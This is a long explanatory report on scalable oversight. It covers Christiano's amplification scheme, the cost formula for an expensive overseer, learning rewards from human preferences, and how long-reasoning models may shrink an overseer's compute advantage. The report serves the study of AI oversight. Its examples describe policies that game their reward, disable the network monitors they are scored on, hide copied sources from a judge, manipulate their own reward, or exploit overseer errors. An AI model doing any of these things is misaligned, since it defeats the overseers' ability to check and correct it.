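# Can the overseer still outthink the model? Long-reasoning AI and training schemes that rely on a slower, costlier supervisor

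## Why the overseer was meant to think longer than the model it trains

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can keep judging the work of AI systems when there is too much of it, or it is too difficult, for them to check unaided. In several proposals, a fast model does a task and a slow process judges the result, using far more effort than the model did. The slow process may be a person with AI assistants, or many copies of the model working together. The extra effort should keep the judge ahead of a model that may be quicker and, on some subjects, better informed than any person. Today's models often reason at length before they answer, so they now use a great deal of effort too, and it matters why the judge was meant to use more and how much more it needed.

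A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writing each one takes roughly the same amount of computing work. Researchers call that work compute and measure it in arithmetic operations or hours on a chip. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning therefore uses about a thousand times as much compute as the same model giving a ten-token reply.

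In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task, and an overseer scores the attempt. The overseer can be a person, a short program, another model, or some combination of them. Each attempt, from the prompt to the final output, is called an episode, and its numerical score is called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats thousands or millions of times.

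For a board game, the overseer can be a single line of code that returns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Most of what people want from a capable assistant can't be scored this way, and rough substitutes fail by rewarding something other than what people meant. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter when the wish is granted literally. An office-cleaning robot can fail in the same way. Its owner cares about the verdict they would reach after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can inspect a million practice cleanings that carefully. An engineer therefore rewards the absence of visible dirt, and the robot learns to push the dirt under the rug. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, spent much of 2016 and 2017 looking for a way to train on the owner's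 careful verdict instead.

### Christiano's cycle

In March 2017 Christiano described a scheme that begins with H, a human expert whom the designers trust, and A, a model. H judges A's attempts at tasks, and reinforcement learning trains A on those judgements. A ends up weaker than H but far faster. Christiano expected A to be able to do roughly the tasks that H could do and that the learning algorithm was good enough to pick up. Researchers now call this step distillation because it transfers the skill of a slow system to a fast one.

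Distillation alone produces models that are each weaker than their teacher, so the other part of the scheme, amplification, builds a stronger teacher out of the weak model. H gets an hour to make a single decision and can ask A thousands of questions in that time. Christiano wrote this combination as Hᴬ. He hoped that a person with thousands of quick consultations would reach much better decisions than A does alone, and he did not mind that the combination would use thousands of times as much compute as A.

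Hᴬ then trains a new model, A⁺, which runs as fast as A but has learned from a better judge. With help from A⁺, H judges better still, and the cycle repeats. The person still spends only an hour each time, so all the added strength comes from the assistants, and through them from compute.

Christiano called the agents he wanted benign, and he argued by induction that they would stay so. If H is benign and the training step works as intended, A is benign; if A is benign and amplification introduces no other preferences, Hᴬ is benign. He noted two weaknesses in this argument. A small chance of failure at each step may grow exponentially over many rounds, and the cycle stalls unless amplification can lift a system past every level of ability. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, described such a stall as an obstruction,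 meaning a division of all possible policies into a lower and an upper group such that no amount of amplifying a policy in the lower group yields one as good as a member of the upper group.

Training a separate model for each round would waste compute, so Christiano also sketched a version in which a single model assists its own overseer during training. But a model that helps set its own reward can get stuck in a loop in which it manipulates the score and the manipulated score rewards manipulation. To break the loop, H must sometimes judge without the model's help or consult an older copy of it.

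He put the odds that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at perhaps as high as 50%, and the first experiments followed in 2018. He deliberately limited the scheme to components that learn their behaviour end to end. He expected it would probably run into trouble with systems that plan extensively, using a model of the world to look ahead before they act.

### What the extra thinking was for

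Although people usually worry that advanced AI will be smarter than its overseers, Shah argues that the overseer can be smarter than the model being trained. The overseer is a human with AI tools, and together they can outdo it. The team's strength comes from compute. The team needs that strength for two jobs, which place different demands on the overseer.

One of the overseer's jobs is to get the information the policy has about its own output. Christiano called this informed oversight and illustrated it with a model that must produce an original painting but instead copies an existing one and changes a few details. The model needed to look at only one painting to make the copy, but a judge who sees only the result may have to compare it with every existing painting to detect the copying. Even a much cleverer judge can miss it, because the judge lacks the model's information about how the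 painting was made.

The overseer must be better informed than the policy about what counts as good. The policy's best guess at the overseer's verdict is then also its best guess at the truth, so it can expect the highest reward by doing the job well. Otherwise, the policy can find outputs that it expects to score well but turn out badly. The score need not match people's preferences perfectly, but if two outcomes earn the same expected reward, the policy should have no way to predict which one people would prefer. Christiano thought this much more realistic than a perfect score, provided that the overseer could use far more compute than the policy.

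But in the painting case, compute alone does not close the gap between the overseer and the model. If the model consulted a particular picture through an attention mechanism, the part of a network that selects which inputs to draw on, the designers can show the overseer that picture. If the model instead stored the picture in its weights during training, the designers have no such record to show. Christiano suggested also training the model to explain its output, for instance by pointing out resemblances to its sources. He noted that this is awkward because the model is rewarded for outputs that the overseer rates highly, and an honest explanation will sometimes lower the rating.

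Suppose a company trains an AI to protect its network and rewards it whenever the monitors show no attack. Optimizing for that reward can produce a policy that disables the monitors. An overseer can guard against this by approving only actions whose benefits it understands, but then it also rejects good actions it doesn't understand, such as a better particle accelerator design based on unfamiliar physics. A developer who accepts that limit falls behind competitors who don't. The overseer therefore has to be capable enough to follow the policy's reasons, or the developer must choose between safety and usefulness.

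The overseer's other job is to avoid being fooled. If the reward process has a flaw, a policy under strong training pressure tends to find outputs that exploit it. Christiano hoped the overseer could resist such attacks because it would be smarter than the policy and could see some of its reasoning. Seeing that reasoning lets the overseer concentrate on the attack the policy has chosen instead of guarding against every possible one.

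A commenter on his post pointed out a problem with this, which is that the policy could exploit the overseer without planning an attack. Training might happen to produce a train of thought, about some unrelated subject, that triggers an error in the overseer's judgement and earns a high score. Training would then reinforce it, and an overseer watching for hostile intent would see none. Another reader replied that the overseer could inspect the whole sequence of models that training produces and look for such an exploit as it develops, though this would take more of the overseer's time.

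Another discussion of the same problem compared the policy to a lobbyist working on a politician, or a spy evading a counterintelligence officer. The objection was that the lobbyist knows more than the politician and has thought about the bill for longer, and the spy has seen things the officer has not. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer sees everything the policy sees and has more compute. Whatever reassurance this offers depends on both conditions.

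The overseer could instead demonstrate the task for the policy to imitate, which would avoid some of these problems but create others. In Christiano's illustration, the overseer, H, stacks blocks quickly and the tower stands 99 times out of 100. The policy, A, is clumsier, and its tower always falls when it stacks quickly. A would do better to stack slowly, but H never does, so A has no slow stacking to imitate. An overseer that judges A's attempts can reward it for stacking slowly. Shah concluded that direct supervision, in which the overseer scores what the policy does, was the most promising path, but that its main practical defect was that it is very time-inefficient.

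### The price of oversight

Christiano gave that inefficiency a formula. Training with an expensive overseer costs extra in two places. Learning itself may slow down, because the policy needs more practice when its reward comes from a learned approximation, and more again if the designers train it on deliberately difficult cases so that it behaves well in unfamiliar ones. Then there are the calls to the overseer, whose cost is the number of calls per call to the policy, multiplied by the price of one call relative to the policy's. In his terms:

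overhead = learning slowdown + (share of calls that go to the overseer) × (overseer's cost relative to the agent)

He said he would be happy with an overhead of 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%. The first 10% comes from slower learning. The other 10% comes from the overseer, which uses a thousand times as much compute as the policy on each case but judges only one case in ten thousand.

Write q for the judged share, the fraction of training episodes that the overseer evaluates, and k for the compute ratio, the compute that the overseer spends on one judged episode divided by the compute that the policy spent on it. Then

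overhead ≈ slowdown + q × k

and the two symbols pull against each other. A developer who will spend 10% on judging can afford a k of 0.1 ÷ q. If the overseer judges every episode, it gets a tenth of the policy's compute for each. If it judges one in a hundred, it gets ten times the policy's compute, and at one in ten thousand it gets a thousand times. A head start in thinking is affordable only for an overseer that rarely speaks.

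In this formula, a larger k increases the compute that training needs, but developers want it because it lets the overseer examine an answer more thoroughly than the policy did in writing it. k is the overseer's compute divided by the policy's. In 2017 the policy's compute was small, so Christiano could consider values of a hundred, a thousand or a million for k.

Training a separate model for each of the cycle's N rounds would naively require N times as much training. Christiano thought designers could avoid most of this increase by reusing earlier training, or that it would be small because the early, less capable models need much less training. If each model takes only 20% as long to train as the next, all the earlier ones together add 25% to the final model's training time. He wanted the fractional overhead to shrink towards zero as the underlying systems grow stronger, but he did not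 prove that it would.

### Judging a few episodes and learning from all of them

The formula then depends on q being small. To keep it small, Christiano turned to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which he had proposed in 2016. The policy trains on many episodes and is judged on its performance across all of them, but it receives the true reward on only a small fraction. In one version the scored episodes are a random sample. In a more interesting version, the policy can request scores on the episodes where it would learn the most from them.

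A developer could discard the unscored episodes and train on the rest, which is sound but very slow. Learning from the unscored episodes as well usually means finding quick signals that predict the slow verdict, and learning when to trust them. The cleaning robot might find that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection quite well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts the answer to that question. Occasional full inspections show whether these signals still work. If the robot hides dirt under the rug, what the owner sees at a glance no longer predicts what an inspection would find, so the robot makes its own quick feedback less reliable.

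Experiments soon showed how far a few judgements can go. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games without ever showing them the score. Instead a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, adds the numbers over a clip to get a total R, and treats the person's choice as a weighted coin toss:

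probability that clip 1 wins = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made, assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's outputs as its reward. People then compare clips of the policy's new behaviour, the reward model is updated on their choices, and the cycle repeats.

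On the robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. Some runs came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm used for comparison, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and five hours for a whole task. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without anyone writing a reward function for it.

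Christiano and colleagues had people give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Another version of their abstract puts the figure at about 0.1%. They estimated that using a separate reward model cuts the human input by roughly three orders of magnitude. This is good evidence for a small q, but weaker evidence for the rest of the scheme, because the reward model scored all of the agent's behaviour and the policy was trained on those scores. The slower human judgment therefore influenced the policy only through a network that did no long thinking of its own.

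In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played extremely long volleys. They concluded that human feedback has to continue throughout training. The tasks were also not a hard test of informed oversight, since a person can generally tell from a two-second clip whether a robot is standing up, and the agent has no hidden source to copy from. The method failed on Qbert, the task closest to the painting problem, where the clip did not give the judge enough information.

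### Dai's doubts

In a discussion of informed oversight, Wei Dai, a cryptographer and persistent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked why an expensive overseer would not make Christiano's systems uncompetitive with those of developers who used cheap reward functions. Christiano replied that the expense is acceptable only if the overseer is used rarely enough. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, the developer must evaluate the reward less than a tenth as often as the policy runs.

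Judging a tenth of episodes is a generous upper limit. If the overseer uses ten times the policy's compute on each episode it judges (k = 10) and judges 10% of them (q = 10%), judging takes as much compute as the policy itself, which doubles the total. To keep judging at the 10% of Christiano's earlier example, the overseer could judge only one episode in a hundred. Christiano added that even a tenfold slowdown could be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works. That defence holds against a rival who also gives it up, but not against one who keeps it and scores every episode with a program that uses little compute.

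Dai also asked whether Christiano had reason to think that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would keep pace with ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2017 experiments support a qualified yes, since the evidence was stronger for robotics tasks than for games and the human judgments were quick and easy to make. Another commenter worried that a few evaluations might not contain enough information to determine a complicated reward, in which case better use of the unscored episodes would not help.

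He also asked why the scheme needed reinforcement learning. People use it when they have no one to demonstrate the task, when judging takes less effort than demonstrating, or when they want to surpass the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply, because the overseer could already do the task better than the policy. Others in the discussion answered that, with limited compute, finding an output the overseer approves of may be much easier than reproducing the overseer's own, as with the clumsy block-stacker.

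Dai's last doubt was about the policy's internal computation. A policy trained on a simple reward function may come to contain an accurate copy of it and use the copy to test many candidate actions before choosing one. A policy can't contain an accurate copy of an overseer ten times its size, so it would have to use a rough model instead. Each test would take more of its limited capacity, and it would consider fewer candidates with poorer heuristics. It might then perform worse than a rival trained on a simple reward, however rarely the overseer is consulted and however small q × k is. Dai had no experiment to show this, and the overhead formula doesn't account for it. If he was right, the policy's inability to contain its overseer is a handicap but also a protection, because it makes the overseer's mistakes harder for the policy to find.

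## How long reasoning upsets the balance

In 2017 Christiano could plan for a large ratio, k, of overseer compute to policy compute because policies used so little. Reasoning models use much more. They are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and up to a point their answers improve as they write more. Researchers call this inference scaling, which means improving results by using more compute each time a model runs instead of training a larger one. When the policy reasons for longer, k falls unless the overseer's compute rises in proportion.

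### How much compute an answer now takes

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, noted that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, then the company's smallest reasoning model, on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. At o3's highest setting, a single puzzle cost about $3,000, according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from early 2025. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord attributed most of the gain from the first reasoning models to chains of thought about 30 times longer than before, and a smaller part to better reasoning at the same length. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he estimated that the number of tokens a model generates per task had grown about 100,000-fold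 in seven years.

Developers have since replaced all of those models, and evaluators now work with budgets in the millions of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the compute that agents need for a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The fitted curves rise more slowly than those round numbers suggest, with tokens increasing at most in proportion to human time. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues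 (2026) allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks. On several of them, including a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores kept rising at budgets well above those that published evaluations usually allow.

These totals overstate how much the models write, because an agent re-reads its own history at each step and evaluators count the re-read tokens. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task. Ord guessed in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that around a million of them were new output.

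METR more recently let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. R&D World reported that running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the full set of small interactive games in ARC-AGI-3, a successor benchmark, cost $26,098. The best-known case of a long run is the proof that OpenAI's agents found in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. By the company's account, quoted in Willison's (2026) *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the proof took about 88 hours from the launch of the first agents.

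The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, however, falls over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The April 2025 model needed about 43 million output tokens, and the December 2025 model about 5 million. This is only a limited help to the overseer, because developers mostly train a policy on tasks it sometimes fails, and the policy uses the most compute on those tasks.

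### The erosion argument

Set beside these numbers, Christiano's assumption looks shaky. The strongest case against it runs as follows.

1. An overseer can judge the policy well, and resist its tricks, only if it is more capable than the policy on the case in front of it. In Christiano's scheme that extra capability comes from spending more compute on the case.
2. A reasoning model already spends heavily on each answer, and training has taught it to spend well. By the time the overseer sees the answer, the policy has done much of the slow thinking that the overseer was supposed to add.
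3. Further thinking brings smaller and smaller gains, so an overseer that goes on from where the policy stopped gets little for its compute.
4. To keep its old lead, the overseer would have to increase its spending as fast as the policy does, and no oversight budget can grow by a factor of thousands.
5. A developer can pay for longer judgements by judging fewer episodes. But long episodes are already scarce, because each one uses up so much of the training budget, and the policy ends up learning from too few verdicts.
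6. So either k sinks towards 1 and the overseer no longer outthinks the policy, or the judged share q sinks until its verdicts no longer steer the training.

Step 1 is Christiano's view. Steps 2 and 3 rest on measurements by Ord, AISI and others. Steps 4 to 6, and the calculations below that test them, are this report's own derivations from Christiano's formula, and none of these researchers has made those claims.

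### Episode length cancels out

If the overseer consists of compute, its budget can keep up as the policy's reasoning gets longer. Suppose a training run has N episodes of L tokens each, so the policy uses N × L tokens. If the overseer judges a fraction q of the episodes and uses k × L tokens on each, it uses q × k × N × L tokens in total. The ratio of the overseer's tokens to the policy's is therefore q × k, which doesn't depend on L. Judging a longer answer takes more compute, but generating it takes more by the same factor, and the developer has already agreed to pay for that.

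Suppose a policy has a training budget of 10¹² tokens, its overseer has k = 200, and the judged share is 0.1%. For simplicity, assume that policy and overseer tokens cost the same.

| | 500-token answers | 50,000-token answers | 50,000-token answers, overseer fixed at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2 billion | 20 million | 20 million |
| Judgements | 2 million | 20,000 | 20,000 |
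| Overseer's tokens per judgement | 100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Compute ratio k | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| Overhead from judging | 20% | 20% | 0.2% |

The overhead is 20% for both the short and the long answers. But if the overseer's budget stays at 100,000 tokens, k falls from 200 to 2, and the overseer can do little more than read the answer and think about it for the same number of tokens. Oversight also becomes a hundred times cheaper, so the overseer is not limited by a lack of money. The developer could use the savings to judge 10% of the episodes, which would bring the count back to 2 million judgements and the overhead back to 20%. Each judgement would still get only 100,000 tokens, for an answer a hundred times as long.

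Christiano's design keeps k steady without anyone adjusting it. His human expert consults the model thousands of times to make a decision. If each consultation is as long as one of the policy's answers, a thousand consultations take a thousand times as much compute as one answer, whatever its length. The argument that long reasoning erodes the overseer's advantage therefore holds only if something prevents the overseer's compute from growing in proportion to the policy's, or if the extra compute stops helping.

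### People cannot grow in proportion

The most obvious obstacle is human reading speed. At 250 words a minute and about three-quarters of a word per token, a person reads a 500-token answer in a minute and a half, a 50,000-token answer in two and a half hours, and a million tokens in 50 hours. These times cover only reading, whereas the contractors of 2017 needed a few seconds to reach each verdict.

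At the extreme, a model's output is too long for an overseer to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several proof-checking programs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, which passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading that at two minutes a page would take more than four working years. Programs could do the overseer's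 job here only because they can check a proof exactly.

Given enough time, people do have an advantage over AI agents. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) compared agents with past contestants on programming contests where answers can be better or worse but never perfect. The agents' progress levelled off within a day or so, while the strongest human contestants kept improving for days, and on one contest the top ten overtook both agents tested. METR's spending experiment found a similar pattern. Below a certain budget, the agent was the cheaper way to get a given improvement, and above it the human was. That budget was only about $3,300 even for the best of the six models tested. METR did not test the stronger models released from mid-2026 onward, so the threshold has probably changed since.

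So a human overseer might well outthink the policy given three days, but might not given an hour. Suppose the developer in the worked example had an expert spend three working days on each of the 20,000 long answers. That would take 60,000 days, or about 240 person-years, and would cost $72 million at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled work. A large AI company could pay that, but it would have to find 240 suitable experts and wait a year for them to finish, and a longer run would need the experts again.

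A model overseer usually has a fixed budget too, because the developer has to cap its tokens somewhere. How hard a task looks seems to be a poor basis for the cap. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that human difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens an agent used on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 real software problems. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. To hold k steady, the developer must instead set the overseer's budget after the policy has finished, based on how many tokens it used. The policy's own behaviour then affects how closely it is checked, which is uncomfortable in a trained system.

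### What extra thinking buys

An overseer whose whole advantage is extra thinking can keep its lead despite diminishing returns, depending on how fast they diminish. On its hacking tasks, AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens per attempt, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If the policy uses L tokens and the overseer uses k times as many, the overseer's lead on such a curve depends on log(kL) − log(L), which equals log(k). With 200 times the policy's compute, the overseer is between seven and eight doublings ahead whether the policy wrote 500 tokens or 50,000. This lead lasts until the success rate approaches a ceiling.

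Liu and colleagues supply a useful yardstick. They use Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Suppose a system makes several independent attempts at a problem and keeps the best. Liu and colleagues prove that the best of n attempts outranks the best of m by

400 × log₁₀(n ÷ m) Elo points

whatever the task, provided that ties don't occur. An overseer with k = 200 that spent its whole budget this way would stand 920 points above a policy making one attempt, and would do better 200 times out of 201. With k = 2 the gap is 120 points, and the overseer would do better two times out of three, against one in two for an equal. That is a much thinner margin on which to rest a safety argument.

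Real agents can gain more or less than the yardstick of 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Liu and colleagues ran four agent systems on fourteen open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. At small budgets, several systems gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase because they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, with results pooled across problems, all four gained less than 400. An overseer working in one long session would therefore get a shrinking return on a constant k, as the erosion argument requires.

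Splitting the token budget across several sessions recovers some of the loss. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355. But this approach requires a way to recognise the best attempt, and these experiments used an automatic scorer. A training scheme with an exact scorer would hardly need a slow overseer. When the overseer is the only judge of quality, it has to choose among its own attempts with the same judgement it is trying to improve.

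AISI found that extra compute helped most where an agent could check its own work by running code or testing an attack, and did little where feedback was weak or absent. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Christiano wanted a slow overseer for tasks like HealthBench's, which have no quick test of success. These results come from models solving tasks, though, and the benefit of extra thought may differ when judging a finished answer. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones did, so both the next overseer and the next policy may keep improving up to larger budgets.

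### Fewer episodes, fewer verdicts

In the worked example, longer answers cut the number of verdicts from 2 million to 20,000 at the same overhead. Twenty thousand may be enough, since the 2017 experiments on robots and Atari games needed only hundreds or thousands. But the number keeps falling as episodes get longer. If an answer takes a million tokens, the same budget of 10¹² tokens covers a million episodes, and judging 0.1% of them yields a thousand verdicts from which to learn everything people care about in a million-token piece of work.

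Ord estimates how little a model can learn from each verdict in reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, so it can learn something from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands conveys at most about 16 bits of information. Once the model can predict most of what comes next, Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are left to learn.

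A reinforcement-learning episode that ends in success or failure conveys at most one bit, however long it was. It reaches that maximum only when the policy succeeds half the time. In general, if the policy succeeds with probability p, the verdict conveys

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

which is about 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. With reasoning chains of over 10,000 tokens, typical of the first generation of reasoning models, the policy therefore gets less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. On long agent tasks of around a million output tokens, it gets less than one bit per million. Ord concludes that training at the frontier offers something like a millionth of the information per unit of compute that pre-training does.

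In the worked example, the overseer's 20,000 verdicts carry at most 20,000 bits if each is a plain pass or fail. That is 2,500 bytes, or about a page of plain text. A program that scored all 20 million episodes could deliver a thousand times as much. If the developer uses both, the overseer's careful judgements compete with a far larger volume of cheap scores in the same training run.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, this reasoning sets only an upper limit on how much a model can learn, and the model may learn much less from either kind of training. Information also varies in value, since whether a task succeeded matters to anyone doing it, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment matters to almost nobody. An overseer can also give more than one bit of feedback by awarding partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful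 bits from a finer score.

Ord's best guess at why reinforcement learning has worked so well, despite conveying so little information, is that it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while the breadth of today's models comes from pre-training. If he is right, this is awkward for oversight, because training would change the model most on tasks where a program can grade millions of answers. Its behaviour on other tasks would depend on habits from pre-training and a small number of slow judgements.

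### Compute between one verdict and the next

Lukas Finnveden, an AI safety researcher, proposed a related measure. Before reasoning models appeared, he had argued that the first very capable AI systems would get their results from large amounts of mediocre thinking, and that this would make them fairly easy to supervise. When a reader asked whether reasoning models had overturned this picture, Finnveden replied that the quantity to worry about is "FLOP until feedback", not the total compute a system uses. FLOP until feedback is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the model performs before it produces an output and learns how good it was.

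The compute a model uses before it gets feedback is tiny in pre-training, where feedback comes after every token. In reinforcement learning on chains of thought, it grows with the length of the chain. Going from 500-token to 50,000-token answers multiplies it by a hundred, even if the overhead from judging stays the same. Finnveden thought a rise in this measure makes systems more dangerous, while a rise in total inference compute adds much more usefulness relative to the added danger. He suggested two companion measures: the compute used before the model's reasoning has to pass through something a person can read, such as a written token, and the compute used before the model gets feedback on results in the world rather than on its reasoning.

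His case for optimism had four parts:

- If developers don't train long thinking end to end, meaning that they don't reward whole chains of thought for their final result, supervision stays easy. The model may think for a long time, but it thinks in English, and each step is weak compared with what a human supervisor can do.
- Training long thinking end to end is expensive, so developers may not do it, or may accept the cost of avoiding it.
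- Even after such training, the reasoning may remain fairly readable.
- If the model reaches good recommendations by reasoning in something close to English, a summary that people can follow ought to exist, and developers can reward the model when people find the argument good instead of when the recommendation turns out well.

He then conceded that o3 had probably involved enough end-to-end training to undercut most of the benefits he had hoped for from the first two, but guessed that the last two survived. In the forum post on inference scaling, the author first expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to amount to rewarding good reasoning steps, and counted this as mildly good news for safety. After a reader objected, the author withdrew the claim and wrote that more such training would be bad news.

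Judging steps instead of whole answers would fix much of the arithmetic problem. If each 50,000-token episode is cut into 500-token steps, the budget of 10¹² tokens again contains 2 billion units to judge, and 0.1% of them is 2 million. But Finnveden saw that nobody can evaluate a step from the middle of a long argument without first taking in what came before. That means reading 25,000 tokens on average in a 50,000-token episode, well within a budget of 100,000, but half a million in a million-token episode. He expected that developers could train AI assistants to help with this without adding too much risk, which again raises the question of who checks the assistants.

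### Waiting for slow systems

A compute ratio counts operations but doesn't account for how long they take. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 88 hours to find, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write it out in Lean and verify it. If the overseer had to think sequentially for 200 times as long as the solvers, it would need about two years. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait only to the extent that the work can be split into independent parts.

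A developer waiting for slow verdicts during training either leaves chips idle or keeps updating the policy on quicker signals, in which case the policy has changed by the time the verdict on it arrives. The Pong agent of 2017, trained on feedback collected entirely in advance, is a small example of the harm outdated judgements can do.

The policy's own slowness also limits how much it can help the overseer. Christiano's human expert relied on a model fast enough to consult thousands of times within an hour. If each answer takes an hour, the expert can still ask thousands of questions, but only all at once, without using one answer to frame the next question. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that if a company scales up inference a hundredfold, it can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. The overseer then has fewer assistants to draw on, unless the company buys more chips.

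Ord doubts that training will remove this burden soon. By his estimate, a developer must increase reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in thinking time, so longer thinking is usually the cheaper way to improve. Using one of METR's charts, Ord found that AI agents cost between $0.40 and $40 for each hour of human-equivalent work where they were most economical, and that o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its abilities. He suspected that the prices behind some of the OpenAI figures were too high. He also saw moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. Others dispute this because, at the task length each model completes half the time, the ratio of AI cost to human cost has not grown from one leading model to the next.

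Epoch AI responds that Ord's 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts that OpenAI published without numbers on the axes, and that better training methods have probably improved the exchange rate since. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. A commenter on the forum post argued that developers build slow, expensive models mainly to generate training data for the next model, which then does the same work faster.

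If that continues to work, Christiano's arrangement returns in a new form, with a slow reasoning model teaching a faster version of itself and k large again. Ord describes a version for language models in which developers let a model reason at length, train a successor to give the same final answers without the hidden steps, and repeat. He thinks this is plausible, but notes that the gains might run out early, each round might take too long, or each successor might need many more parameters than the last to hold what its teacher worked out.

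## AlphaGo Zero and the first amplification experiments

Slow systems were teaching faster versions of themselves before reasoning models existed. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The day after the announcement, Christiano called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for the cycle he had proposed, and in 2018 he and two colleagues tried that cycle on puzzles that a program could split into parts. Both teams published enough numbers to estimate the compute ratio k and to see what the teacher gained from its extra compute.

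### How the search taught the network

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. It takes a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move and an estimate, v, of who will win. A player that always took the network's favourite move would be playing on intuition. AlphaGo Zero instead uses the network inside a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game and puts most of its effort into the promising ones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, build each search out of many short simulations:

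1. Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree of continuations it has already explored. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move, and U is a bonus, U = c × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move), where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant.
2. When the search reaches a position it has not seen, it runs the network on that position once and stores the move probabilities and the estimate of the winner.
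3. It passes the estimate back up the path and updates the averages and the visit counts.

Early in a search, the bonus steers simulations towards moves to which the network gives high probability. The bonus for a move shrinks as its visits accumulate, and the search shifts towards moves that have led to good positions, so it can choose a different move from the one the network initially ranked highest.

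During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The share of visits that each move received became the training target, π. When the game ended, the rules supplied the winner, z, as +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the error in the network's forecast of the winner. The second grows as the network's move probabilities, p, drift away from the search's. The improved network went back into the search and made the search stronger too. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain from each round as small, but there were many rounds.

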